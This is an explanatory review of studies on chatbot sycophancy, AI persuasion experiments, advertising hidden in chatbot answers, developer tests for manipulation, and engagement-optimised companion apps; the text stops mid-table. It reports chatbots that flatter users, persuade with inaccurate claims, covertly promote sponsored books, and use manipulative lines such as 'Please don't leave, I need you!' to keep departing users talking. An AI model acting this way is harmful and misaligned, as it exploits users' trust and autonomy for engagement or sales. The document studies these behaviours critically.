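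*The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored 8,830 answers from several generations of Google's Gemini. Sycophancy was low on average, but more sycophantic answers tended to get worse marks for truthfulness. A single AI judge marked sycophancy and truthfulness at the same time and gave 94% of the answers the best possible mark for truthfulness, so the link may partly reflect how the judge assigns marks.

Whether a model has improved can depend on the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was sycophantic much less often than GPT-4o. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues includes both models, though its version of GPT-4o predates the update that OpenAI withdrew. If every answer is counted, GPT-5 explicitly approved of 4% of the harmful statements and GPT-4o of 15%. On ordinary requests for advice, however, GPT-5 approved 39% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4o. Much of that approval may have been deserved,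 but a company that reports only one sycophancy score can easily miss a change like this, and outsiders can't tell from the score which kind of sycophancy has fallen.

### What reduces it, and what it costs

Developers can reduce sycophancy by rewarding low sycophancy scores, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or by choosing better example answers, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* recommends. In all three model families it studied, the paper also identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that can be used to make the model more or less sycophantic. Simple instructions can also work. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot differed from their sycophantic one only in its instructions about how to respond to people's views.

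Warning the user seems to do much less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the margin of error for feeling in the right extends to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worth having. A banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no measurable effect.

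Meng's letter warns that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use, and experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In one, people felt more emotionally supported by a sycophantic chatbot than by a neutral one, although both had the same instructions about tone. In another, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 55% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. So people lose something they value when a chatbot stops agreeing with them, even if it speaks kindly. They don't seem to lose useful advice, since they rated the information from the sycophantic and neutral chatbots about equally.

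People probably want agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already somewhat sycophantic. A company might therefore be able to remove the most extreme flattery without losing users, but it would have less commercial reason to reduce sycophancy further.

Warmth and agreement can be separated to some extent. In the Science study, the disapproving chatbot was also told to be polite and empathic, and the approving replies had the same effect on people's judgement whether they were friendly or machine-like. However, training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a Nature paper that Ibrahim and colleagues cite.

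A developer could also overcorrect. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on the pushback test, but it would be useless to someone who had found a real mistake. A model that always blames the user would get a perfect score on the 2,000 forum posts, because every poster in that set was supposed to be at fault. A better test would include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, and would lower a model's score for wrongly disagreeing as well as for wrongly agreeing.

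## How persuasive are chatbots, and how is that studied?

In a persuasion experiment, researchers choose an opinion, tell a chatbot to argue for it, and measure how far people move towards it. This differs from sycophancy, in which the chatbot follows the user's opinion.

In most of these experiments, participants first rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree with a statement, for example that the UK should raise the state pension age. Software then randomly assigns each person either to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group that nobody tries to persuade. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups. Some researchers ask for another rating weeks or months later to see how much of the effect has lasted.

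Suppose six people take part in a very small version.

| | Ratings before | Ratings after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a persuading chatbot | 20, 50, 65 (average 45) | 38, 60, 70 (average 56) |
| Chatted about something else | 25, 45, 65 (average 45) | 28, 44, 69 (average 47) |

The chatbot's group rose by 11 points, but the control group rose by 2 although nobody had tried to persuade it. The effect is the difference between the two averages afterwards:

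56 − 47 = 9 points

Real studies use hundreds or thousands of people per group and adjust for small differences in starting ratings. A 9-point effect doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Even the person who moved furthest in this example, from 20 to 38, still disagrees with the statement.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Their paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later appeared in *Science*. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid, but the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

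A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message that GPT-4o wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The researchers then compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pre-training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
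| A program that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.3 |
| The same kind of program, added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among commercial models, which companies train in different ways, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5, which is probably a much larger model.

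That version of GPT-4o is probably GG, judging by its date. OpenAI restored GG after withdrawing HH, and Altman also called GG too sycophantic. The experiments can't show whether the same training made the model both flattering and persuasive.

The program that picks replies is a reward model, like the one Meta trained to predict hearts, but it predicts changes of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program chose the one it predicted would move the person most. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, at least as much as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Williams and colleagues had used only simulated users, but this program learned from real people's reactions which replies would influence other real people.

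Information about the user mattered surprisingly little. The researchers gave models a person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and political party. No method increased persuasion by more than one point. Other researchers have found larger benefits from tailoring messages to personality, and a chatbot that remembers months of private conversation has far more information about the user than these models had. The result is therefore good evidence against the fear that a few demographic details make an argument irresistible, but weaker evidence about chatbots with long memories.

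### The cost in accuracy

Facts and evidence were more persuasive than storytelling or appeals to moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 such claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. They compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

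The changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also lowered the accuracy of the open models by about 2 percentage points. The researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, with about 30% of claims inaccurate.

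The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When researchers told a model to make up information in one test, its claims became less accurate, but it did not become more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many claims probably starts to run out of true ones. If so, a developer could demand accuracy without making its model much less persuasive, but a company that measured only persuasion would have no reason to notice the errors.

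Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI* (2024) that talking to a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues reported that language models could also persuade people to believe such theories. The effect depends on what the chatbot is told to argue.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

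Earlier experiments, including one on personalised debates with GPT-4 by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), suggested that chatbots could persuade as well as or better than ordinary people recruited online. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert humans instead. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

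| Persuader | Number of people | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 13 |

Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

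The AI's replies averaged 294 words and were ready in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI did as well as the coached debaters but no better. Most of its lead over them had come from saying more in the same time.

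The AI's advantage might be smaller elsewhere, partly because of the study's rules. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so a campaign worker with a file of good answers might do better. Canvassers also normally work face to face, and all the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might not have the same advantage over someone the listener knows and trusts.

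### What "nearly three times" compares

In the last experiment of the 2026 study, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what donations achieve.

Compared with a control group that had a non-political chat, people who talked to the canvassers gave about 6p more and people who talked to Claude gave about 17p more. The "nearly 3x" in the original preprint is the ratio of these two increases (17.2 ÷ 6.4 = 2.7). The ratio of the total amounts given is smaller, because the control group also gave something. A revised version of the paper puts the increases at 21.3p and 6.6p, a ratio of more than three.

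The ratio is also less certain than it sounds, because the margin of error for the canvassers in the original analysis ran from almost nothing to nearly 13p, and a small change in the canvassers' figure would change the ratio a lot. The difference of 10.8p, with a margin from 6.4p to 15.1p, is a better guide. Claude clearly raised more from a £1 bonus in a text chat, but nobody yet knows whether it would also raise more in monthly donations from people's own bank accounts.

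In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, between about four and ten months after most of the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had also faded. When participants received a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. A single conversation seems to have little lasting effect on political views, but it can change a vote or purchase made the same day. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

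Almost all the transcripts remain private, because they often contain personal data and because the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, worries that others could use them to train persuasive models. This precaution is sensible, since Hackenburg's earlier team trained such models on its own transcripts, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how fairly the AI argued.

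### Advertising hidden in the answers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this kind of persuasion in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, they asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book, having secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five recent chatbots.

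Afterwards, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score below is the average share of correct guesses per person, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
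| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the search page and the neutral chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade made a very large one. The warning and labels helped more people identify the sponsored books, but the drop in how many chose them was small enough to be due to chance.

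The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but they also added caveats to the other books or described them in a few flat words. Playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praise did. This is only a correlation, because each chatbot chose its own tactics. Still, it suggests that fact-checking claims about the promoted product would miss much of the influence, since a chatbot can steer a customer by describing the alternatives without enthusiasm.

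Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. People persuaded by a chatbot kept their book about as often as the others did, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine conviction. Persuasion did not make people value their choice less, but more than 60% of people in every group took the dollar, so most had not valued their book much to begin with. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them.

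The stakes were low, and people might resist more when buying a car or a pension. On the other hand, the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would pay to reach people already likely to want the product.

In Tang, Sun and colleagues' *GenAI Advertising* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot for ordinary tasks such as planning a trip. Some versions worked advertisements into the answers, with or without a label. Most people who saw advertisements noticed brand names, but fewer realised that these mentions were advertising, and about half of those shown a label missed it. One participant assumed that the chatbot named certain online courses because they were popular and trustworthy.

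People rated the GPT-4o version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than GPT-4o without any. They liked it less when the advertisements were labelled, and many called the practice manipulative once they knew about it. Each group had only about 30 people, so these comparisons are rough. The chatbot also advertised in every answer where the product was even remotely relevant. When it helped a teacher write a job application, for example, it inserted a sentence about how much the applicant enjoyed using Canva, a design program. Tang and Shin (2026) argue in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that companies are close to selling this kind of advertising.

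### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI has promised not to take that step. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it began showing advertisements on 9 February 2026 to logged-in adults in the United States who use the free plan or the low-cost Go plan. More expensive plans stayed free of advertisements, as eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* (2026) reports. OpenAI set these rules:

- Advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers.
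- They appear separately from the answers, with clear labels.
- Advertisers can't see conversations, and OpenAI doesn't sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, which otherwise draws on the current conversation and past chats.

People on the free plan can also turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day. On 26 March, OpenAI reported that the test had not affected its measures of users' trust, and said it would expand the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI also updated its privacy policy to explain what advertisers can and can't see.

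The book experiment suggests that the most important rule is the one that keeps advertising out of the answers. Sponsored books gained a great deal when the chatbot argued for them, but little when they only came first in a neutral list. If OpenAI follows this rule, its advertisements should work more like those on a search page.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that OpenAI is keeping its promise about advertising. They could ask the same questions with and without advertisements and compare the answers, but a slight bias against an advertiser's competitors would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. OpenAI's figures on trust don't confirm it either. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, people trusted a chatbot full of hidden advertising because they didn't know it was there. Trust scores could therefore stay steady whether OpenAI kept its promise or broke it without users noticing.

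### How developers test for manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of how a developer tests its own model for manipulation. In total, 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India took part in experiments with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, money and health. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

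Akbulut and colleagues separately measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs and actions change compared with a control group. Both measures are needed. For example, model A might use fear tactics in 40 of every 100 conversations and change people's beliefs by 1 point on average, while model B might use them in 5 and change beliefs by 8. A would look more dangerous in a count of attempts, and B would look more dangerous in a persuasion experiment. Developers would want to fix both models, because A treats people badly even when its tactics fail.

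In one version of the experiment, the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. The control group read cards instead of talking to a model. Participants could then act on their opinion, first by committing to something in principle and then with money. Before leaving, they had to watch a video explaining the experiment and pass a quiz on it.

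Gemini used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed what people believed and did. The results differed by topic and country, so a model that passes a test about health in Britain might still fail one about money in India. The model was not consistently more successful when it used these tactics more often, so a developer can't estimate a model's influence just by searching its transcripts for guilt trips and threats.

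When someone changes their mind after a conversation that contains both good arguments and a guilt trip, the experiment can't show which of them worked. For this reason, the researchers call their second measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. The cards in the control group also favoured one side, so the experiment measured only what the conversation added to the effect of one-sided reading. Because the researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both versions, the tests don't show how often Gemini would try to manipulate an ordinary user without such a goal.

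### From volunteers to users

A chatbot that changes someone's mind about the pension age with true and relevant facts has not manipulated them, however large the effect. If large effects counted as manipulation, the best teachers and doctors would be manipulators too. So a company or regulator can't judge from a persuasion score alone whether a chatbot treats people fairly. They also need to know whether its claims were true, what it left out, and whether people knew what it was trying to do.

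The number of claims is a harder case. In a typical conversation of 14 minutes, 37 claims would mean one about every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Each claim may be a legitimate reason, but the listener ends up relying on the impression that there are many. Human debaters do this too, but their opponents can answer, while in a private chat only the user can argue the other side. A chatbot arguing for a policy could reduce the problem by giving fewer facts and citing their sources, though the experiment with slower, shorter messages suggests this would also make it less persuasive.

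The reward model raises a different concern, because it selects replies only by how much they are likely to persuade the listener. Klenk would call this manipulation even when every reply is true. The fall in accuracy suggests the concern is practical as well as philosophical.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part in research and were paid. Few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes discussing benefit rules with a chatbot, so the political experiments probably overstate how much one could persuade someone who came across it by chance. They may understate its effect on someone who uses it every day, tells it about their life and has reason to trust it because it was right about other things.

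People who join a debate expect others to try to change their minds. Members of r/changemyview did too, although they had not agreed to argue with an undisclosed AI. A teacher who asks a chatbot for a job application letter has no reason to look for a sales pitch in it. A company that lets its chatbot promote things in such a conversation is using trust that she gave it for help with the letter, and a small "Sponsored" label doesn't seem to be enough to put her on guard.

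## Do chatbots keep people talking at their own expense?

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their makers benefit when people talk longer and come back more often. This doesn't necessarily make users worse off, just as few people regret spending a whole evening on a novel. To find out whether users are worse off, researchers have to measure something besides time spent in the app.

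### How a company trains for engagement

A company that wants more engagement picks a measure of it and trains a program to predict which replies will raise that measure. The chatbot then sends the replies predicted to raise it most, and the company confirms the gain with an A/B test on live users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes each step for Chai, a companion app with millions of daily users.

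The main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. Three sessions of 4, 6 and 50 messages have a mean of 20. If the user in the longest session sends another 12 messages, the mean rises 20% to 24, although the other two sessions haven't changed. Chai had many short sessions and a few very long ones, so a few heavy users could account for much of an improvement.

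The team then labelled replies as engaging or unengaging based on what users did next, because paid annotators would have been slow and expensive. In the simplest version, the last reply before a user stopped talking counted as unengaging, and every earlier reply counted as engaging. The team trained a reward model on these labels, much as Meta later did with hearts. For each message from a user, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model with extra training on novels, did not change.

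A friendly "sleep well" is usually the last reply in a conversation, so this way of labelling counts it as a failure, while a reply that gets a departing user to write again counts as a success. Meta's hearts, by contrast, rewarded farewells. Irvine and colleagues did not test whether Chai's chatbot became more likely to keep departing users talking, but their labels rewarded it for doing so.

In the live tests, the team randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and usually compared conversation length over 12 hours. They then tested the most promising versions for 30 days, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. One of these longer tests compared three reward models with the plain chatbot.

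| What the reward model predicted | Gain in conversation length | Gain in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

A user who asks for a different reply is rejecting the one on the screen, which is closer to a judgement of quality than staying is. The model that predicted only whether people would keep talking produced the longest conversations but brought the fewest people back, though the gains in returning users have margins of error of about 4.5 points. So even a company that cares only about keeping its customers may do badly by prolonging each conversation.

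According to the abstract of Irvine and colleagues' paper, conversations grew by up to 70%, which "translates to" a gain in retention of more than 30%. But in the test with the 30% gain, conversations grew by only 17%, and the largest increase in length reported in the body of the paper is about 54%. These figures are all relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users had stayed for a month with the plain chatbot, a 30% gain would bring that to 130. The researchers did not publish the actual retention rates or measure whether anyone was better or worse off.

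### What happens when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when someone tries to leave a conversation. They first searched real conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. Most people just stopped typing. In the longest conversations, however, more than half said goodbye, so a company that responds to farewells mainly reaches its most involved users.

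The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a standard goodbye and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app, so the "1,200 real farewells" mentioned in the abstract did not come from real users. Two of the researchers classified the replies and almost always agreed.

In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none, so a companion app can evidently let people leave without manipulating them. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, like the goodnight plea in the earlier example, and 13% described physically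 holding the user back.

The audit can't show where these replies came from. A developer might have written them into the instructions, or training for engagement might have favoured them. The researchers also picked popular characters at random on several of the apps. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and some may have written theirs to be possessive. Chai, whose makers had published their method for prolonging conversations, had the lowest rate of the five. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, so this doesn't rule out engagement training as a cause, but it is a reason not to assume that such training produced every clingy reply to a goodbye.

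De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies (the neutral one in a plainer version) and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

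| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Wish to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in the story | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

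All five tactics kept people talking longer than a neutral goodbye did, though the most effective one added less than a minute and a half. The abstract reports an increase of "up to 14×", but the average message counts give a ratio of nearly 16. Both ratios are large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again.

People who kept talking often still wanted to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had written again after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. After the chatbot, Jessie, had begged several times, one participant reassured it and told it to take care. Others were annoyed, especially when Jessie role-played grabbing their arm. Anger was associated with more messages but not with more time, which fits people writing a sharp reply and then closing the window. Guilt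 did not explain any of the effects, though it might with a companion someone had known for months, since these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. People who got it stayed longer than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did.

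A company would also have most reason to keep the curiosity line. Pleading and grabbing made people want to quit, so a long enough A/B test might eliminate those tactics. The curiosity line held people longest and had no measurable effect on their wish to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Friends often say the same thing to each other. On Klenk's account, it becomes manipulation when the chatbot says it because it works, whether or not there is anything to add.

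Pressing users to stay when they try to leave is one of many possible dark patterns in chatbots. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list 37 in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, they collected hundreds of patterns that researchers had already documented in other digital products and kept those that could apply to chatbots, particularly chatbots for social or emotional use. Designers can use the list to check a product before release. But the list includes patterns because they are possible and relevant, so the total of 37 doesn't measure how often chatbots use them or how much harm they do. Most of the patterns still need a study like the one De Freitas and colleagues did on goodbyes.

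### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

An extra minute with a chatbot does little harm, but months of extra minutes might make people lonelier or more dependent. Fang, Liu and colleagues, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025).

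The researchers had some people type to the chatbot, some speak to a neutral voice, and some speak to a more engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes, although the conversations differed. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition. Those who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive also tended to depend on it more.

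Participants were randomly assigned to conditions but chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and worse outcomes could arise in several ways. Suppose half the participants score 7 out of 10 for loneliness and use the chatbot for 20 minutes a day, while the other half score 3 and use it for 5 minutes. Even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, the heavy users will still be 4 points lonelier at the end. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start only partly solves this problem, because someone who goes through a breakup in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

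Some evidence suggests that lonely people seek out chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which students who used chatbots based on GPT-3 were markedly lonelier than comparable students. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines users' own accounts of dependence on AI companions, including one from a person who was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". The chatbot might have made this person more isolated, or it might equally have been the only comfort available.

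The lack of an effect from the assigned conditions is also less reassuring than it sounds. Every condition involved a chatbot, so the trial could not compare using one with not using one. It could also have missed small effects. For a simple comparison of two equal groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

in standard deviations. With 981 people divided evenly between the two voices and text, *n* is 327 and *d* is about 0.22. An engaging voice that raised emotional dependence by a tenth of a standard deviation would probably have gone unnoticed, and across hundreds of millions of users that might matter.

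### Longer studies, and studies without a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. This is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive by nature. But the participants might not have sought out a companion themselves, and someone who downloads one after a divorce may form a much stronger habit.

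*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart. People who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, and the study links this to less contact with other people. The result held whether or not the analysis included the 108 people who had given up chatbots by the second survey.

A year is long enough for someone's social life to change, but these users decided for themselves whether to keep or drop a companion, and losing touch with friends could both lower a person's well-being and make a chatbot more appealing. Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, which works only if it correctly describes how the people who didn't answer differ from those who did. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic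 chatbot spent no less time with others than people with a neutral one, so the idea that companions reduce time with friends still lacks experimental support.

Experiments have also found benefits. De Freitas and other colleagues reported earlier in 2025 that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. In one of their studies, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. These findings don't contradict the year-long survey, because talking to a companion can relieve loneliness in the short term and still leave someone with fewer friends a year later. It can also help one person through a bad month while giving another a reason to stay at home.

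### How many users show signs of trouble?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the best-known estimates. Besides the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Based on the number of users implied by the 560,000 mentioned earlier, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

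OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Software has to detect this attachment from the conversation alone, which is hard when the condition is rare. If 1,500 in a million users were unhealthily attached, a program that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges having to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. It also warns that its estimates may change a lot as its methods do, so a lower figure next year would not necessarily mean that fewer people were attached. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of these problems.

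OpenAI trains its models to discourage emotional reliance on them. If a user says they prefer talking to AI, the model should be kind about it but encourage contact with real people. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut poor responses on emotional reliance by about 80%. On a set of difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The two figures have different baselines and can't be compared directly, but the clinicians' figure at least doesn't depend on OpenAI's software to judge the answers.

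OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed safeguards in long conversations among the things the company still had to strengthen. Training a chatbot for engagement tends to produce such conversations. OpenAI has since reported that its newer models stay more than 95% reliable in long, difficult ones.

### Do return visits show that a chatbot is useful?

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and be more likely to return. OpenAI's spokeswoman made a similar argument for return visits, the measure that had favoured HH. This is a reasonable starting point, because people usually stop using things that don't help or amuse them, and a company that ignored this would be substituting its own taste for theirs. In the Chai tests, people came back more often when the app avoided replies that users tended to reject, which looks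 like an ordinary product improvement.

A long conversation isn't evidence that people enjoy a chatbot or find it useful if something else keeps them talking. In the farewell experiments, both the curiosity line and politeness had this effect. Irvine and colleagues found that a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%, so impatience also affects their length. Return visits are harder to inflate with a single trick than conversation length, but people may return to a chatbot they wish they could give up.

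The shortage of causal evidence has begun to concern legislators. Virginia's *Supplementary Report* (2026) on AI chatbots recommends transparency rules partly to "build the evidence base", which implies that the current evidence is thin. Companies are in the best position to provide more. Chai randomly assigned at least 10,000 new users to each version and followed them for a month. By the formula above, a study with groups of that size could detect a difference in loneliness as small as 0.04 standard deviations if everyone answered a short survey. Many would not, but if a quarter did, the study could still detect a difference of 0.08, much smaller than the MIT trial could detect. The company would also have to survey people who had stopped using the app, because some may have left after it made them feel worse.

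## What happens when the system itself chooses the experiments?

Chai's staff decided which reward models to compare and when each test would end. A program can make those decisions too. In a 2016 paper, Bird and colleagues argued that this creates risks that people had largely overlooked in the controversy over Facebook's experiments. They were especially concerned about services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. For instance, a navigation app can learn whether a back road is quick only by sending somebody down it, and a driver who relies on the app can't easily refuse.

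In a talk on the paper, Bird and colleagues used three principles from research ethics: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising their risk) and justice (distributing the risk fairly). It is hard to check in advance whether an experiment will follow these principles when the system plans much of it while running it.

### A bandit algorithm, step by step

Suppose a chatbot has two ways to answer a common question. Reply A helps 60% of users and reply B helps 50%, but nobody knows this yet. A simple bandit algorithm works like this:

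1. It keeps a tally for each reply of how many users got it and how many said it helped.
2. Nine times in ten, it sends the reply with the better record so far.
3. One time in ten, it picks A or B at random.
4. It adds the result to the tally and moves on to the next user.

Once A leads, 95% of users get A, because half of the random picks are also A. The table applies these invented figures to 2,000 users.

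| | Get A | Get B | Helped, on average | Fewer helped than if all got A |
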